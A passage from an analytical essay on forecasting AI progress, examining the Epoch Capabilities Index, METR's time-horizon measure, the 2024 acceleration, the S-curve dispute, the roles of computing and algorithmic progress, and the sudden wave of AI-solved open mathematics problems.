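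Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described rapid progress towards AI systems far more capable than humans. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion, according to Todd.

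### Speed or smoothness

Most of the errors Todd describes are in the same direction, as we would expect if forecasters misjudged speed. If they had only made their ranges too narrow, more outcomes would have fallen outside them in both directions. But the errors aren't independent. A single acceleration in AI could have made forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue too low at once, so a dozen misses may provide little more evidence than one.

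Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. One was to misjudge speed by treating a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as much smaller than a rise from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. This mistake applies mainly at low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

The other mistake is harder to classify. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and often forecast something halfway between. Suppose the old trend was a doubling every year and the new one a quadrupling. A forecaster who gave them equal weight on a logarithmic scale would expect an 8-fold gain in two years, but the gain would be 16-fold if the faster trend continued.

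A forecaster who expects uneven progress might compound growth correctly and still predict too slow a pace, because they believe recent progress was partly a temporary spurt. But caution about a new trend isn't necessarily a bias. joelbkr notes that the apparent change of pace around 2024 in one popular measure, the length of tasks AI can complete, rested on only about 20 effective data points. At that stage, it was hard to tell a lasting change from luck.

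The width of forecasters' ranges would be better evidence of how smooth they expect progress to be. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within the stated range and two were too slow, but five forecasts are far too few to show whether the ranges were the right width. Even in a large set of forecasts, the widths would reflect both how much forecasters expect progress to vary from year to year and their doubts about the trend, the test and the companies' plans.

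### An experiment on smoothness

A direct test would tell people how fast a technology improved and ask them only how evenly it did so. Researchers could draw 40 cost series at random from a broad list and remove the names, units and dates. For each one, participants would see only the first and last values of a decade, for example a fall from 100 to 37. They would then answer two questions:

1. In how many of the ten years did the cost rise?
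2. What range would contain about eight of the ten yearly changes?

Participants would know the total change, so most errors about speed would not affect their answers. They would not see the years in between, so they could not read the variation off a chart.

For a technology like solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, the cost should rise in two or three of the ten years. About 80% of yearly changes should lie between a fall of 25% and a rise of 10%. Someone who answered "between a fall of 15% and a fall of 5%" would be expecting a volatility of only about 0.04, which is less than a third of the true figure. Researchers could score each answer as

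smoothness score = ln(expected volatility / actual volatility)

A score of zero would mean the person's expectation was correct. A negative score would mean they expected progress to be smoother than it was, and a positive score would mean they expected it to be more uneven. If Greenblatt's suggestion is right, scores should be positive.

Negative scores would be ambiguous, because people may give ranges that are too narrow whatever the subject. To test this, the researchers could show another group the same numbers, labelled as the price of a crop. If both groups gave equally narrow ranges, the error would have nothing to do with beliefs about technology. The question about how many years the cost rose would be another check, since people don't answer it with a range.

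Researchers could use other groups of participants to test where the biases come from. One group might learn the technology's name and read about a famous inventor before answering, and another might read about the many teams that worked on it. If stories of lone inventors make people expect uneven progress, the group that read about the inventor should give higher smoothness scores for the same technologies.

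## Whether AI capabilities rise along one steady trend

Many of the AI forecasts that Todd scored were each about a single test. One test can't show whether AI has improved steadily over many years, because models tend to go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon cover longer periods. For both measures, two straight lines fit the data better than one, with progress speeding up in 2024, and the latest scores suggest it may have sped up again in 2026. Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, so it's much less clear whether other abilities have followed the same path.

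### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one number for each model. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. It assumes instead that each model has a single hidden ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a sharpness, meaning how strongly its scores separate better models from worse ones:

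score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and sharpnesses that best match all the known scores. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

The table shows what the formula predicts for two invented benchmarks, both with a sharpness of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 160 |
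|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

The index combines the two benchmarks into one scale with equal steps of 10 points. At 150, progress would seem to have nearly stopped if judged by the easier benchmark alone, and to have barely begun if judged by the harder one.

The steps are equal only because the formula treats a rise from 50% to 88% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 98%. A formula with a slightly different shape could fit the scores about as well and make the steps unequal. The trend line uses only models that set a new record, so it can't show a decline. People also usually design benchmarks to be just hard enough for the best current models. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, the index could keep rising at the same rate. The formula can correct for this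 only if it has the right shape for every benchmark. Epoch AI itself calls the assumption of a single ability over-simplified.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

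1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the remaining tasks.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task time / time horizon)^β)

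where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the time horizon is two hours, the model should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person. A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

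This is essentially the same formula as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the hidden ability. Because each model attempts the same tasks, its time horizon depends almost entirely on how many of them it completes. Completing another 6% of the tasks roughly doubles the time horizon, so if the number of tasks completed by a model family rose steadily, its time horizon would grow exponentially.

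The exponential trend also depends on tasks getting harder for AI in a regular way as they take people longer, so it isn't merely a matter of definition. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose regularly over most task lengths, but tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

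Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every time horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would understate progress. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

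### The acceleration in 2024

METR's original analysis found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates with more tasks, increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks | Yearly growth, updated tasks |
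|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth was faster in the later periods with both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's in the original analysis and 61 times as long with the updated tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

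Epoch AI found an acceleration at about the same time. In an early analysis, it estimated that the index had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a later comparison, it estimated a rise of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024.

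Epoch AI tested for the acceleration with a form of hindcasting, comparing how well eight kinds of curve forecast the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast only slightly better than several smoothly accelerating curves. The test is good evidence that progress sped up on three of the four measures, but the margin is too small to show whether the pace rose once or has begun to rise continuously.

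The initial jump was small. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counted a jump only if it was worth at least ten years of progress. The change in slope mattered much more than the initial jump, which accounts for less than a quarter of the roughly 22-point gap between the lines by December 2026.

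After the change, the record on the index rose at a nearly constant rate. It went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year.

### The scores of late 2026

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend line Epoch AI had fitted to records up to June gave a forecast of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the range.

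From June to November the record rose by about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. But five months is a short period, and the scores of recent models are uncertain by about three points either way. In mid-August the record was two points below the trend line, so someone who checked then might have suspected a slowdown.

Other evidence points to a second acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's study of progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open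 to several interpretations.

It is hard to tell from the time horizon whether AI capabilities rise along one steady trend, because the best models can now do most of METR's older tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, but with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks.

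Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn that progress is also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether the 2024 acceleration was real

The apparent acceleration could have been luck, because the time horizon trend was at first based on only a few data points. joelbkr noted that luck would become a less plausible explanation as more data came in. The index has stayed close to or above the faster line since September 2024.

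The stretch of equally hard tasks that Fithian found could also have contributed to the acceleration. The best models' time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to an hour in February 2025, so they crossed that stretch around the time of the acceleration. But progress stayed fast afterwards. The rise from one hour to about 12 by February 2026 implies a doubling time of 97 days. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was really 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 144 days, still well below seven months.

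A harder objection to answer is that the same distortion may affect both measures. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning have appeared since 2024. They suit reasoning models, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The index may therefore now give more weight to what the newest models do best.

METR's tasks could have a similar effect. About a quarter are very short, and most of the rest involve many steps. Suppose a model's chance of getting any one step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate rises by only 5 percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 12% to 36% on 20-step tasks. So once models reached the longer tasks, steady improvement on each step could have made the number of tasks completed, and with it the time horizon, rise faster.

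joelbkr suspects that the tasks in METR's tests have become more like the tasks that companies train their models on. Both need answers that a computer can check cheaply. The measured progress would then be real but would cover a shrinking share of what people want AI to do. Some of the harder tasks also let the model check its score repeatedly as it works, which may favour AI.

WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. This fits the idea that the acceleration on other measures is an artefact, because WeirdML is a single benchmark whose content didn't shift towards reasoning. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that AI companies hadn't trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI could also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of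 WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

Two years of fast progress are unlikely to be luck, but they could still be an artefact, because a permanent change in the benchmarks could make the trend steeper for good. A better test would give old and new models a fixed set of tasks under the same conditions, using tasks written before 2024 and outside mathematics and programming. If the newer models still improved faster, a change in the benchmarks could not be the reason.

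### The S-curve dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. Growth on an S-curve starts out exponential and then slows towards a ceiling:

percentage growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 90% of its initial value, which is very hard to distinguish from an exponential in noisy data. At half the ceiling, called the inflection point, the percentage growth rate has halved and the yearly gains in hours start to shrink. METR had found that an S-curve would put this point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025.

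The S-curve matched the data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But an error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. Suppose a curve predicts 20 seconds for a model with a time horizon of 2 seconds, which is ten times too high, and 150 minutes for a model with a time horizon of 170 minutes, which is only 12% too low. When the errors are squared, the second counts more than 4,000 times as much as the first. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a tenfold error counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

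Within months, new models had passed the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. The best models around the curve's inflection point had time horizons of just over an hour and a half, so its ceiling must be about twice that, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated time horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks, but its range of 1.8 to 21 hours included values below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its range, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. METR had switched to its updated tasks by then, but the switch raised the time horizon of the models it remeasured by at most 55%, which is too little to explain the gap.

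Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The inflection points in this model are at November 2024 and June 2026. Its time horizon forecasts are similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off. This fits the older idea that a long exponential trend can consist of overlapping S-curves from separate innovations.

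The predicted levelling-off hasn't appeared so far. The Epoch index rose by more than 11 points between June and November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also found continuing exponential improvement on some tasks. Five months is too short to rule out a slightly later plateau, and the Epoch index and METR's time horizon are different measures.

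The broader claim, that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, is much harder to test, because if progress continues, anyone can attribute it to a new breakthrough afterwards. To test the claim, forecasters would need to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough. METR makes the related point that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where progress will level off.

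### Whether different abilities rise together

METR has estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. For example, AI is much weaker at operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

joelbkr concludes that a useful starting assumption is that AI's level differs greatly between fields while its rate of progress is similar, though he doesn't think this is literally true. If it held, a weak field would simply be behind. With a doubling time of four months, a field where the time horizon is 2 minutes would be about two years behind one where it is 2 hours.

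However, joelbkr's range for similar trends, a doubling every three to seven months, is wide. Over two years, a time horizon that doubled every three months would grow 256-fold, while one that doubled every seven months would grow 11-fold. Two fields that started with the same time horizon could end up more than 20-fold apart. The slopes differ far less than the levels do, but still too much to forecast one field precisely from another.

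WeirdML illustrates both parts of the idea. In early 2026, a time horizon based on WeirdML was doubling about every five months, which is within joelbkr's range, but the horizon itself was almost four times as long as METR's. WeirdML also shows that fields that improve at similar rates needn't speed up at the same time.

Abilities that depend on judgement are still weak. In METR's November update, AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. These results show AI's level at only one date, so researchers would have to repeat the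 same tests on later models to find out whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming.

joelbkr suggests that training on large amounts of general text improves many abilities at once, whereas later training on specific problems mainly improves the abilities that companies choose. If so, all fields could improve at some shared base rate, with programming and mathematics improving faster for as long as companies focus on them.

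### One factor across models or one driver over time

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others too, so a single score can summarise many tests. This common factor across models doesn't mean that all abilities improve together over time. The table shows invented scores for two models in each of two years.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2025 | 1 | 1 |
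| Large model, 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| Small model, 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| Large model, 2026 | 5 | 3 |

In both years, the larger model is better at mathematics and at writing by the same amount, so a single factor perfectly describes the differences between each year's models. But only mathematics improved from 2025 to 2026.

AI capabilities can have a common driver over time even when models' scores in any one year show no common factor. Suppose one company's model is best at mathematics and another's is best at writing, but both models get better at both skills every year because chips get cheaper.

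Even if models had improved at mathematics and writing for entirely separate reasons, newer models would be better at both, so the scores would be correlated in data that cover several years. The Epoch index covers models from 2023 to 2026, so part of the single ability inferred from it may simply reflect that most scores rise over time.

To distinguish a common factor from a common driver, researchers could compare models released in the same month to look for the factor, and compare each model with its predecessor to look for the driver. If new versions that improved unusually much in mathematics also tended to improve unusually much in writing, the two abilities would share an influence. A larger training run would be an obvious candidate, because it can improve both in the same release. Such a pattern would be evidence of a driver within AI, but not of one that AI shares with solar panels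 or chemicals.

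## What each explanation predicts for AI progress

If larger training runs improve many AI abilities at once, progress should slow when the runs stop growing. If progress depends mainly on how fast researchers learn, it could continue at much the same rate even then. So explanations that fit the same past trend can give different forecasts once conditions change. Four changes would be especially informative: slower growth in computing, AI systems taking over most AI research, a major new method, and a switch to different benchmarks.

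### Computing and algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation an AI system needs to reach a given capability. If a company's computing power grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, it can train a model that with the old methods would have taken 12 times the previous year's computing power.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the contributions of computing and algorithms separately. It compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share methods, so differences between them show what extra computing achieves. Epoch AI then calculated how much of the overall rise in capability could be explained by extra computing, and attributed the rest to algorithms. On this estimate, the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and algorithms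 account for just over half of the rise in capability. But the central estimates for the three families ranged from fourfold to 20-fold, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. An Epoch AI newsletter reviewing such studies gives an estimate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were among the best in the world at the time.

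Computing still matters, because algorithmic progress can depend on it. Researchers use computing to test new methods, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some efficiency gains also come from training a small model on the output of a large one. Estimates usually count only the small model's computing, so they attribute to algorithms gains that the large model's computing made possible.

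Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in computing. Even if chips got cheaper at the long-run rate for transistors, a dollar would buy only about 1.65 times as much computing each year. To quadruple its computing in a year, a company would also have to spend about 2.4 times as much. If growth in computing drives AI progress, then that progress depends largely on growth in investment, which can stop much more suddenly than improvements in chip technology.

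### Many advances or a few

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models had become more efficient through many small advances. They replaced one component of a small modern model at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing the model then needed to perform as well. Most components made a difference of less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they came to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

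The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Its advantage over the previous design, the long short-term memory network, grew with the amount of computing. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger models of 2023.

| Source of improvement, up to 2023 | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switch to the transformer | 352-fold |
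| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had attributed only about 20% of the gains over nine years to the transformer, or nearly two years' worth of progress. It treated the transformer as the same sevenfold improvement for small and large models.

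If the advantage does grow with computing, a single invention can look like years of steady algorithmic progress. In the extrapolation, the efficiency of transformers relative to the older design rises by 63% a year as computing grows 4.1-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything new. If computing only doubled each year, it would rise by about 27% a year. By contrast, a more recent variant remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer from year to year.

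This is evidence against the idea that averaging over many advances made algorithmic progress steady, at least in the first stage of training and up to 2023. But the 2023 estimate extrapolates from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to models that used about 10,000 times as many. The estimated total is also 6.5 times smaller than an earlier one, and many small advances could explain part of the difference. Better data could also explain part of it, but the experiments didn't test that. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that data may have contributed more than algorithms.

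### If computing growth slows

Suppose computing grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and then the growth in computing falls to twofold. The resulting rate of AI progress depends on how this slowdown affects growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| Response of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in efficiency | Combined yearly factor | Gain in three years | Time to gain 1,728-fold |
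|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in computing | 3-fold | 12 | 1,728-fold | 3 years |
| Speeds up enough to compensate | 6-fold | 12 | 1,728-fold | 3 years |
| Carries on independently | 3-fold | 6 | 216-fold | 4.2 years |
| Slows in proportion | 1.7-fold | 3.5 | 42-fold | 6 years |

Slowing from fourfold to twofold growth halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, its yearly factor falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7.

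A strong version of the computing explanation predicts the last row. If human learning sets the pace of algorithmic progress, the third row is more likely, because researchers would keep learning at their usual rate. Shared targets could produce the second row for a while, because a company trying to stay on schedule could put more people to work on data and methods as long as that still brought gains. Averaging is compatible with any row, but implies that progress would stay smooth at its new speed.

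Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an argument for the last row in three steps:

1. The length of task a model can complete depends on its training computing multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need computing, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. This is the equation that described research on chips, with computing in place of researchers.
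3. Task length and computing have both grown exponentially since 2019, so one must rise as a fixed power of the other.

Together these imply

growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of computing

Halving the growth of computing would then halve the growth of task length. If the number of human researchers also matters, the growth of task length would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

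Whitfill and colleagues checked the model against two families of language models and found that task length rose with computing at a similar rate in both. This supports the first step. Only the second step separates the last row of the table from the third row, and it can't be tested on models already trained with fixed methods.

They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower growth in computing from about 2028. AI would then succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates assume that task length doubles about every seven months, but it has recently grown much faster. At the pace between early 2025 and early 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027, before the slowdown began, so only harder milestones would be delayed.

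Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in the computing used for training. This is evidence against a simple link between the size of training runs and capability, but it doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, because their measure of computing also includes experiments. In one of their checks, they assume that training takes only a tenth of the total.

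### If AI systems do most AI research

If the pace of human learning limits AI research, progress should speed up greatly once AI systems take over the research, because companies can train a system once and run many copies of it. If computing power is the limit, progress should speed up less. A thousand copies would compete for the same chips to run their experiments, so they could speed up progress only by choosing better experiments or designing ones that need less computing power.

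Whether the acceleration feeds on itself depends on the returns to research, r. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the effort they supply each year rises in step with efficiency. Then

time for the next doubling of effort = time for the last doubling × 2^(1−r)

If the last doubling took a year, the next takes about 17 months when r is 0.5, a year when r is 1 and eight and a half months when r is 1.5. Each doubling is faster than the one before if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1, but progress continues either way.

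Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that many of them contain two opposing errors. Assuming that efficiency grows only about threefold a year makes r too low, while crediting research with gains that came from using existing methods at a larger scale makes r too high. The newsletter's author thinks a runaway acceleration is possible but unlikely, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15%. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't be used to judge how likely such an acceleration is, because it rules one out by assumption.

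Large-scale experiments may be especially hard to avoid. A method like the transformer has a modest advantage in small models and a large one in big models, so researchers who can run only small tests may discard it. AIs doing the research would face the same problem, however clever they were.

Averaging predicts faster and smoother progress, since more attempts should bring more advances each year. But copies of the same AI system may have the same ideas and overlook the same possibilities. Their successes and failures would then happen together, and progress could become less smooth as it sped up.

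Progress may already be speeding up for this reason. METR's assessment suggested that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, though better data or more experimental computing could also have contributed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that could help outsiders judge this, including the share of AI research that AI does and how the company divides its computing between uses.

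### If someone finds a major new method

If progress is steady because it averages over many advances, one new method should barely affect the overall trend. Reasoning models are the best recent test of this. They brought only a small initial jump, as expected, but the trend then became about twice as steep, which averaging would not predict.

If growth in computing drives AI progress, a new way to turn computing into capability may speed up the trend for a while. Companies start by giving the new method little computing and increase it quickly, so capability rises quickly. Once the method uses a large share of a company's computing, that computing can grow no faster than the company's total, and the trend should slow down again. If progress instead depends on human learning, capability should rise gradually as researchers work out how to use the method. If companies follow shared targets,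 they would spread the gains over several releases, so the public trend would look smoother than the technology's real progress.

Results from pretraining, the first stage of training, show how uneven the parts can be. In this stage, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 onwards, loss fell quickly.

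General capability kept rising because OpenAI made its gains in later training, including reasoning. The steady overall trend therefore included at least one long pause in one part of training. Companies may keep the total steady by moving people and computing power to whichever stage offers the easiest gains. Unlike simple averaging, this version of the common-form explanation would need only a few parts, because the parts don't vary independently.

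The pause might also be partly an artefact of measurement. During this period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and it acknowledges that it had little text to test them on.

### If the benchmarks change

If computing or human learning explains the steadiness, progress should speed up or slow down at the same times on new benchmarks as on old ones, even if every model scores higher or lower on the new ones. If the steadiness instead comes from how progress is measured, changing the measure should change the slope or smoothness of the trend.

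Loss and general capability already disagree. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post as reported by a Japanese site, in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely improved, but capability rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 ranks first of the four models by loss and third by capability. Neither measure is wrong, since they cover different stages of training, but someone who charted only loss would have concluded that progress stagnated in 2024.

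A measure can also affect progress once companies treat it as a target. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards later training, which loss doesn't measure. Loss would then stop improving while capability kept rising. If shared targets explain steady progress, then progress will depend on which measures companies try to improve and which they try to limit.

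Human bias predicts only errors in people's forecasts, such as underestimating how much a faster rate adds up to over several years.

| Explanation | Computing growth slows | AI does most AI research | Major new method | Benchmarks change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Capability growth slows too, perhaps in proportion | Faster, but only as far as AI uses computing better | Faster growth until the new use of computing stops expanding | Old and new tests speed up and slow down together |
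| Pace of human learning | Algorithmic progress continues | Much faster | Gains arrive as people learn the method | Old and new tests speed up and slow down together |
| Shared targets | Companies compensate for as long as they can | Releases stay on schedule at first while unreleased models pull ahead | Companies spread the gains over several releases | Fastest progress on the tests that companies try to improve |
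| Averaging of many advances | Still smooth; slower if advances need computing | Faster and smoother, unless AI systems share the same ideas | Barely visible | Broad tests smoother than narrow ones |
| Selection and measurement | Measured slowdown depends on the tests | Measured speed-up depends on the tests | Looks larger if new tests suit the method | Slope or smoothness changes |
| Human bias | People misjudge the size of the slowdown | People underestimate compound growth | People are more surprised than the trend justifies | People misread the new scale |

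### Open problems in mathematics

Greenblatt suggested that progress in mathematics might be steady because people accumulate knowledge at a steady rate. In 2026, the pace rose sharply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. The six-month total also exceeded the total for 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year.

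The older record is consistent with a steady human pace, but it contains too few solutions to establish one. If solutions arrived at random at a constant average of 0.9 a year, more than a third of 34-year periods would include a year with four or more.

AI may have caused the jump by removing a human limit. A mathematician can work seriously on only a few hard problems at a time and needs years to learn a new area. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. With 4,000 attempts, even a 1% success rate would have produced 40 results.

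Some of the proofs also combined knowledge that people had not put together. The first historically significant AI proof, in May 2026, used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains. One of the most important October results combined two existing methods. If the main obstacle was that no one person knew enough about both fields, AI removed it by learning both.

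The other possibility is that AI's ability rose smoothly and crossed a threshold. Suppose ability rises by 15 points every year, and the difficulty of 100 open problems centres on 180. The formula behind the Epoch index, with a sharpness of 0.2, gives these results:

| Year | AI's ability | Problems within reach | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 165 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 180 | 50 | 45 |
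| 4 | 195 | 95 | 45 |
| 5 | 210 | 100 | 5 |

Ability improves at a steady rate, but the number of new solutions rises ninefold in a year and later collapses. A collapse like this could happen in reality. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than they can replace it. If he is right, the number of famous problems solved each year could fall even as AI gets better at mathematics.

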